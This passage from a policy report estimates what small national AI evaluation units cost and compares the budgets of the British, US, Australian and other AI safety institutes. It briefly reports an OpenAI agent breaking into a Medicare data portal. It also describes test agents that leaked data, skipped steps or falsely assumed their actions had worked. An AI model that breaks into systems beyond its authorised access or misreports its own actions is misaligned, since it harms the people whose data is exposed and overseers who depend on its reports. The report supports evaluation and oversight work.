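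A rival proposal costs more because it includes a building. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends an enlarged American centre with 80–150 technical staff. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would store the trained parameters of closed models in a computing facility with no outside connection, secure enough to withstand attacks by hostile states.

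The chips would be a small part of the bill. FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 chips for such a facility, which would cost $2.8–11.2 million a year at the rental rate of $2.50 per chip-hour (own calculation). Much of the set-up cost presumably goes on security. A small unit can avoid the security cost by testing closed models on the developers' own servers, but then it can't inspect the models' inner workings.

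### The $850 million comparison

IFP argues that $84 million is modest by British standards. It says the US centre would receive $850 million a year if it got the same share of the government budget as Britain's centre does.

A rough check gives less than half of that. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its £1.3 trillion in total government spending. The same share of a $7 trillion US federal budget is about $355 million. Including state and local governments raises US spending to roughly $11 trillion and the result to about $560 million. Scaling by GDP instead gives $660 million (own calculation, using rounded totals).

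The $850 million figure follows from £66 million if total British spending is only about £540 billion (own calculation). That is close to what government departments spend on day-to-day services, excluding state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. IFP may have compared part of the British budget with the whole of the American one. The corrected figure still supports its view that Britain makes a much larger effort.

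The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) made a similar argument, but compared the institutes' funding with private investment in AI. A budget can't be based on such ratios or on shares of GDP, so the estimate below starts with the unit's jobs and tests.

### Building the estimate

The staff numbers come from the earlier estimate for a unit that covers one kind of risk. The review level needs three technical posts and one non-technical post, the released-model level needs six technical and two non-technical, and the pre-release level needs eleven technical and four non-technical.

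For high wages, each technical post costs $350,000 all-in, as in IFP's model. For low wages, it costs $100,000, which is a salary of about $56,000 multiplied by the same 1.8. Policy and operations posts cost 60% as much. The low salary and the 60% are assumptions that a state should replace with its own figures. At high wages, the released-model unit's staff would cost:

(6 × $350,000) + (2 × $210,000) = $2.52 million

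At low wages, they would cost $0.72 million.

The next table shows what the same unit spends on tests and materials. The unit tests ten models a year for hacking ability. In the cheaper version, it raises the limit to 50 million tokens only for tasks that a model has failed at a lower limit, and it pays other companies to run open-weight models. In the more expensive version, every attempt uses all 50 million tokens, and the unit rents servers for two weeks for each of four open-weight models.

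| Yearly cost at the released-model level | Cheaper version | More expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including trial runs and tuning | $88,000 | $355,000 |
| Live monitoring of agents | $14,000 | $57,000 |
| Rented servers | – | $54,000 |
| **Running costs** | **$102,000** | **$466,000** |
| Timing people on the tasks | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Timing people on simulated networks | $7,000 | $10,000 |
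| Contractors to build test materials | – | $114,000 |
| One hacking trial with 46 people | – | $92,000 |
| **Materials** | **$71,000** | **$280,000** |

(Own calculation. Materials are averages over the first three years.)

The cost of contractors depends on how much the unit's own staff can build. One of its three engineers works full time on test materials, which gives the unit three years of an engineer's time over a three-year period. The first set of tasks takes one year, the sandbox three months, and repairs and replacements about five months a year after that. Each simulated network takes six months to a year to build and lasts one or two years. The total is three to five years of an engineer's time, so the unit may have to buy up to two years of work from contractors at British rates.

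A pre-release unit would test five of the ten models twice, once before release and once after. The lower estimate uses ordinary token prices for all 15 rounds. For the five pre-release rounds, the upper estimate uses the much higher price that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, although a developer might charge nothing. The unit also needs new private tasks ready whenever a developer contacts it, so its materials cost twice as much (assumption).

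A review unit runs no tests. It needs perhaps $20,000–50,000 for outside experts and up to $10,000 for software that searches developers' transcripts (assumption).

| Yearly cost, millions of dollars | Review level | Released-model level | Pre-release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at low wages | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| Staff at high wages | 1.26 | 2.52 | 4.69 |
| Running costs | Up to 0.01 | 0.10–0.47 | 0.15–1.09 |
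| Materials and facilities | 0.02–0.05 | 0.07–0.28 | 0.14–0.56 |
| **Total at low wages** | **0.4** | **0.9–1.5** | **1.6–3.0** |
| **Total at high wages** | **1.3** | **2.7–3.3** | **5.0–6.3** |

(Own estimate.)

British pay falls between the two. With salaries at the middle of the AI Security Institute's level 5 range and the same multiplier, the released-model unit would cost £1.6–2.0 million ($2.0–2.6 million) a year (own calculation).

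The staff cost includes ordinary offices, but the totals exclude secure rooms and storage for classified material, which the host agency would have to lend. A state that had to build them would pay more, especially at the pre-release level.

IFP's formula gives $1.8 million, $3.6 million and $6.8 million for the same three headcounts (own calculation). These are slightly higher than the totals at high wages, mainly because the formula applies the technical rate to all staff and adds a second overhead. Both methods use the $350,000 figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

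### What changes the total most

Pay affects the total cost most. Moving from low to high wages adds $1.8 million to the cost of the released-model unit, almost five times the gap between low and high running costs. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change at the released-model level | Low wages | High wages |
|---|---|---|
| Pay METR's average advertised salary for the six technical posts | +$2.0 million | +$1.2 million |
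| Cover a second risk with three more technical posts, before the cost of its tests | +$0.3 million | +$1.1 million |
| Cut the multiplier for overheads from 1.8 to 1.4 | −$0.2 million | −$0.6 million |
| Test 20 models instead of ten | +$0.1–0.4 million | +$0.1–0.4 million |
| Raise the limit for every attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Up to +$0.3 million | Up to +$0.3 million |
| Pay for one biology trial | +$1.9 million, once | +$1.9 million, once |

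(Own calculation. METR's salaries are the middle of its advertised range, without extra overheads.)

A low-wage state has a real cost advantage only if it can hire good people at local pay. If it had to pay all six technical staff METR's salaries, its unit would cost $2.9–3.5 million, slightly more than the unit in a high-wage state that pays government salaries (own calculation).

A rise in token use would increase a low-wage state's budget by a larger percentage, because tokens make up a larger share of it. In the more expensive version, running costs are 32% of the total at low wages and 14% at high wages (own calculation).

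If token use grew 3.5- to 6-fold a year, as estimated earlier, and the price per token halved every year, a $355,000 token bill would reach $1.1–3.2 million in two years (own calculation). Even the lower figure is more than the low-wage unit's entire staff cost.

To choose a token limit, AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits and finding where it is lowest. The cost is high at low limits because few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker gets the best value at the lowest point, but a patient attacker with more money could still succeed on harder tasks, so a unit worried about hostile states should set its limit well above that point.

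### How the estimate compares with real budgets

The American centre is the best check on this estimate. It had $10 million and about 30 staff, or $333,000 per person. The pre-release unit at high wages has $332,000–423,000 per person (own calculation). The American figure is reassuringly close to the low end of that range, although the headcount dates from 2024 and the centre's parent body may pay some of its costs.

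The British institute has up to $429,000 per person, slightly above the estimate. Its grants and its research beyond testing can explain why.

Canada's government keeps about C$4.6 million (US$3.2 million) a year of its institute's original funding for its own office and projects. That is near the top of the estimate for a high-wage unit at the released-model level, the level the Canadian institute seems to have reached. This is weaker support for the estimate, because not all of the money pays for testing.

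Japan's institute, an exception to the pattern, couldn't run its own evaluations even though it received ¥380 million ($2.5 million) from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, enough for an eight-person unit at British pay. Its staff also had to write guidance, whereas the estimate assumes that a unit spends nearly all its time on testing. A ministry that gave those eight people other work, such as drafting standards, would have to pay for more staff or accept fewer tests.

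All the institutes with known headcounts are much larger than eight people, so the estimate for the smallest unit is untested. Small units also do less testing per employee. IFP assumes at least six technical staff for every support post, but the released-model unit has only three for each non-technical post, because it needs a policy adviser and an operations manager however few engineers it employs.

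### Does a small unit give false assurance?

On one view, a poor evaluation unit is worse than none. A government that knows it has tested nothing may stay cautious. But if a small unit uses too few tokens or the wrong tools, it might miss a dangerous ability and report that it found none. Ministers may then relax, and the developer may quote the finding in its marketing.

The objection is strong when the unit finds that a model *can't* do something. Suppose a model fails all 71 of the unit's tasks. Even with perfect elicitation, the model might still solve up to 4% of similar tasks (own calculation of the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/71)). The result is even weaker evidence about tasks of a different kind. A larger unit has the same problem, but it can try more tasks and more approaches to each.

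The objection is much weaker when a unit finds that a model *can* do something. If an agent breaks into the simulated network and the transcript shows it didn't cheat, the success is real even if the unit's budget was small. The unit still has to show that the network resembles a real one, but a minister can act on such a finding and a second institute can repeat the test. A small unit should therefore concentrate on finding abilities and be very cautious about ruling them out.

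A narrow remit also helps. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and go deeper only if they find signs of a problem, according to the AI Security Institute. Light tests are enough to decide which models deserve more attention, but not to clear a model, because they may miss an ability that deeper tests would find.

The unit can also choose questions that larger institutes are unlikely to ask. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that people mostly use applications built on top of models, while much evaluation research looks only at the models themselves. A small state could test the assistant that its own hospitals plan to buy, in its own language and under its own medical rules. As the customer, the state could require access for testers in the contract. The unit would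 need doctors more than simulated networks, so its test materials would cost a different amount from those in the estimate.

A unit with a narrow remit protects the public only if people know what it doesn't test. A minister may not notice that a unit tested a model for hacking but not for biological weapons. The summary of each report should therefore list the risks that the unit didn't test, beside the result and its margin of error. The unit should also be free to report that it can't reach a conclusion, as Apollo Research did when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

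## Which parts can smaller states pay for themselves?

A small state can pay for its own core staff, the tokens to test released models, and running tests in its own language. It would do better to share private hacking tasks and laboratory trials with other states, and to borrow secure rooms from an agency that already handles secrets. At first it can leave out pre-release access, which needs almost twice the staff and still depends on developers' consent.

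### What to fund, share, contract out or forgo

The table sorts the parts of a unit that tests AI models for hacking ability, and includes biology trials for comparison. The sorting is this report's own assessment, based on the costs estimated earlier.

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead and policy adviser | Fund alone | They advise the state's own ministers and answer for the advice |
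| Engineers | Fund alone | Someone has to tell a weak model from a broken test |
| Statistician and security engineer | Share with the host agency or a university | Each is only half a post |
| Hacking expert | Share with the cyber security agency | The agency has people with clearances |
| Tokens for released models | Fund alone | They cost at most $355,000 a year, and the unit stays free to choose its models |
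| Servers for open-weight models | Contract out | The unit needs them for a few weeks a year |
| Tests in the national language or for public services | Fund alone | Other states have little reason to write them |
| Private hacking tasks, simulated networks and human times | Share | One set can serve several states |
| Biology trials | Share or forgo | One trial costs more than a low-wage unit's yearly budget |
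| Sandbox | Fund alone, with free software | Each unit is responsible for its own agents |
| Secure rooms and storage | Share with the host agency | Security rules are national |
| Pre-release access | Forgo at first | Money doesn't guarantee it |

If a ministry contracts out the engineers' work too, it will have nobody to check the contractor's results, although a private evaluator might charge less than three permanent posts cost in a year with few important models. Contractors suit work with a clear end, such as building a simulated network, because the unit's engineers can try out the network before they accept it.

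If states share private tasks, a leak at one partner spoils them for all. To help detect leaks, each state could keep ten extra tasks to itself, which would cost about $23,000 to write (own calculation). If a model did far better on the shared tasks than on the state's own, the shared tasks might have been in its training data. With ten tasks, a state could detect only a large difference in scores.

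A state worried about biological weapons can have a biologist read the results of trials run by others, and it can help fund the next one. If ten states split the cost of a $1.9 million trial equally, each would pay $190,000 (own calculation).

### How much sharing saves

If five high-wage states each ran a released-model unit to find out which models help hackers, they would spend a total of $13.5–16.5 million a year. One joint unit, plus a four-person review team in each capital, would cost 32–41% less, at $9.2–9.8 million a year, or just under $2 million per state. With only two states, the saving falls to about a tenth at most, because each still needs its own reviewers (own calculation).

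States could also divide the evaluation work by risk. At high wages, a unit that added two more risks would pay about $2.2 million a year for the extra technical staff (own calculation). Three states that each covered one risk and exchanged results would avoid that cost. But each would depend on foreign teams for results on the other two risks, and a diplomatic dispute could cut off those results.

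Some possible partners for a joint laboratory already agree on the politics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries, including Singapore and Australia, backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models in September 2026. Paying for a laboratory would be much harder for them than supporting the call.

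An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended letting developers that train models abroad meet Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the committee's report. If the government adopted this, Australia could rely on a foreign institute's evaluation instead of repeating it, but Australian officials would still have to judge whether the evaluation covered what Australia needed to know.

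### The price of a small cyber security centre

Most small states already have a national cyber security centre, which, like an AI evaluation unit, competes with private companies for specialists. Ireland's had a budget of about €5 million and 25 staff in 2021. New Zealand set up its computer emergency response team with about NZ$22 million over four years, starting in 2016. At the exchange rates of the time, that is roughly US$6 million a year for Ireland and US$4 million a year for New Zealand (own calculation).

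A released-model unit at high wages would therefore cost about half as much as the Irish centre did and three quarters as much as the New Zealand team. Adjusting for inflation would make the AI unit look somewhat cheaper. Both countries have about five million people, so a rich state of that size can afford a unit. But the expense is large enough that ministers will ask why one technology needs its own body. They could reasonably decide to put the unit inside the cyber security centre to save on management, security and premises.

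Ireland's experience also supports the earlier warning about pay. In 2021 its government raised the centre director's salary to €184,000 after struggling to fill the post at about half that.

In a middle-sized state, an evaluation unit costs very little compared with the existing agencies. In 2022, Australia gave the Australian Signals Directorate, its signals intelligence and cyber agency, a ten-year expansion programme worth A$9.9 billion. An average year of that programme costs about 125 times the permanent yearly budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute (own calculation).

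### Australia: permanent money and a wide remit

Australia's institute has A$29.8 million (US$20 million) over four years from 2025/26, then A$7.9 million (US$5.4 million) a year with no end date, according to ministerial briefings in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). The conversions use US$0.68 to the Australian dollar, based on the sterling comparison in Weatherall's *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) (own calculation).

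Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that only A$3.5 million of the total was for the first financial year. That leaves an average of A$8.8 million (US$6 million) a year for the next three years (own calculation). Independent senator David Pocock questioned why the institute would get so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. Industry minister Tim Ayres called the investment "substantial" and said the institute would improve over time.

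The permanent budget is well above the estimate for a released-model unit at high wages, but only one of the institute's four teams carries out technical evaluations. The others watch for emerging risks, advise agencies and regulators, and track what those bodies do about the risks. The split between teams isn't public, but an equal share of the permanent budget would give the evaluation team about A$2 million (US$1.3 million), the price of a review unit (own calculation).

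At the American centre's $333,000 per person, the permanent budget would pay for about 16 people (own calculation). They would have to cover many risks. Job advertisements quoted by the blog hey.paris list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, hacking, loss of control over AI, influence campaigns and broader risks to society.

Setting up the institute took at least six months, even inside an existing department. The government announced it on 25 November 2025 and hoped to start in-house tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that the institute became operational on 2 June. In July the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said government agencies had begun testing powerful models, according to Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young's *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded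 in Australia*. The department had warned ministers that buying computer systems and recruiting staff would take several months.

Australia relies on partners for much of the expertise it lacks. Its AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency, as technical partners, and has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. It works with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study how groups of AI agents behave, and with CSIRO on making AI systems follow their users' goals. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with the British institute to share findings and testing methods. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement makes staff exchanges possible, which could give a new engineer experience that a small unit can't provide.

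In our assessment, the Australian institute now seems to be at the released-model level. It has published no evidence that its memorandums give it regular access to unreleased models.

### A new job for the Australian institute

The Australian government has since planned much harder work for the institute. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. Two months later the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. The institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

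The government was still writing the law when Mayger (2026) reported on the plan in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. If the checks include unreleased models, the institute will need at least a pre-release unit, which would cost an estimated US$5.0–6.3 million a year to cover hacking alone. The institute's whole permanent budget is US$5.4 million. A legal right to test models would remove one obstacle, but the institute would still need people to do the testing. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people?" in response to the government's plan.

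Others had already called for a larger budget. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article by the independent MP Kate Chaney in Pearls and Irritations, proposes up to A$100 million (US$68 million) a year. The website Failure First reports that 77% of the 139 AI safety professionals surveyed by the think tank Good Ancestors recommended a minimum operating budget of 25 million, presumably Australian dollars a year. The respondents work in a field that would benefit from the money, but A$25 million (US$17 million) is close to the American centre's current budget. That makes it plausible for an institute that tests for several risks and works with a regulator, though it is far more than a minimal unit needs.

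### France, India and Kenya

The French government announced INESIA in February 2025, according to ActuIA. INESIA brings together the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computing institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of data specialists. Between them, these bodies already have secure premises, hacking experts, statisticians and experience of testing products. INESIA has no public budget or headcount of its own.

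A state with a good metrology institute and cyber agency could copy this model and pay mainly for a coordinator and a few AI engineers. The coordinator would need some authority over the partners' work. Japan's institute lacked such authority over the national laboratories. France can probably test released models, because its partners have the necessary skills and it has taken part in joint tests (own assessment).

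India relies on its universities. In January 2025 its government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which coordinates research at several institutions. The 2024 plan for the wider IndiaAI Mission set aside about ₹205 million for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of the programme's ₹104 billion over five years. At ₹85 to the dollar, this is about $2.4 million, or just under $0.5 million a year (own calculation). That would pay for a review unit at low wages but not for a released-model unit, though the universities may cover some costs themselves. The early projects covered subjects such as bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms, so they are weak evidence that the government could quickly test a new frontier model's ability to hack.

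Kenya belongs to the network and has taken part in its joint tests, but it has no public budget or staffing figures. Its clearest contribution is in languages, because few other members can judge a model's answers in Kiswahili. It has not shown that it can run a hacking evaluation alone.

### What the joint tests achieved

The institutes' network held its first two joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute, and published the results of a third in July 2025.

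The first was a pilot by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts that were missing from a text. Because the three teams ran similar tests on the same model, they could see how much their methods affected the scores.

Singapore led the second exercise, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The models' safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of AI judges also varied, so people had to check their marks.

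Even a small team can afford this kind of work. If a reviewer spends five minutes checking the translation of each prompt and five minutes on each of the two models' answers, a set of about 600 prompts in one language would take 150 hours and cost about $15,000 at the engineer's rate used earlier (own calculation). A larger institute would have to find and pay reviewers for every language, and might not be able to judge how good they were.

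The third exercise tested AI agents, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Singapore led the tests for leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led those for hacking. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan as a leader of the exercise. The teams used open and closed models and tasks from public tests, and focused on how to test agents rather than on ranking the models. Singapore AISI describes the aim of one part as a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages.

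Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The other participants may have lacked the staff or chosen other tasks, so taking part in a joint exercise doesn't prove that a country can run every test in it.

South Korea and Singapore later tested agents together for data leaks in realistic office tasks. Agents often leaked information because they misunderstood the context or made up details, and sometimes because they skipped steps or wrongly assumed that an action had worked. In some cases the model playing the user misled the agent. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reported that human reviewers agreed with the general results but differed from the AI judges on some cases. A team working alone could easily have blamed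 the agent for a fault in the test.

These exercises give small teams methods, partners and practice, but they are a poor source of urgent advice. The members choose the subjects together and may take months to report, while a minister may need an answer about a new model within days.

### Should every state have its own testers?

Chaney argues in Pearls and Irritations that Australia would probably struggle to contribute to international testing with an underfunded institute. According to hey.paris, partners also expect something in return, such as expertise in a particular risk or in how people use AI locally. The American restrictions of 2026 strengthen this argument, because a government without its own testers would have depended entirely on what others chose to tell it.

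The main argument against small units is that they repeat each other's work and compete for scarce people. If 20 states each set up a released-model unit with six technical staff, they would need 120 people, roughly as many as the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (own calculation). Even METR has struggled to hire enough people. A British parliamentary committee noted that the institute's work depends on its ability to attract talent, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If small units hired away the institute's senior researchers, the countries that rely on its findings would also be worse off.

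This drawback is easy to exaggerate. Many engineers can't or won't move to London or San Francisco, and a unit that trains local software engineers adds to the supply of evaluators. Repeating a test is also useful when the result is important, because a second team may notice a mistake. But writing 20 nearly identical sets of hacking tasks would be a waste.

Each state that makes decisions based on AI evaluations should have at least one or two people who regularly run tests (own assessment). They could start by repeating a partner's hacking evaluation on one new model, for at most about $18,000 in tokens. Doing so would keep their skills current and teach them how easily the settings change a score. A full released-model unit makes sense for a state that also needs answers to its own questions, such as whether a medical assistant is safe in its language, or that doesn't trust its partners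 to share bad news.

### After the first grant

Almost all of an evaluation unit's costs continue from year to year, so a government can't treat it as a one-off project. In the estimate for a released-model unit at high wages, test materials account for at most 9% of the yearly budget (own calculation). Even if the unit stopped making new test materials, it would still need to pay its staff and buy tokens.

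Australia has planned for this by funding its institute beyond the first four years. However, the permanent A$7.9 million a year is about 10% less than the average of the previous three years, or about 14% less if inflation runs at 2.5% (own calculation). The government may therefore have to cut posts or tests just as evaluations become longer and more expensive.

A state that can promise only a fixed sum might do better with a smaller team that lasts longer. At high wages, $10 million would fund a released-model unit for three to four years or a review unit for more than seven (own calculation). The review unit could hire permanent staff and still have money to join shared tests, while the released-model unit would have to seek its next grant soon after its engineers had learned the job.
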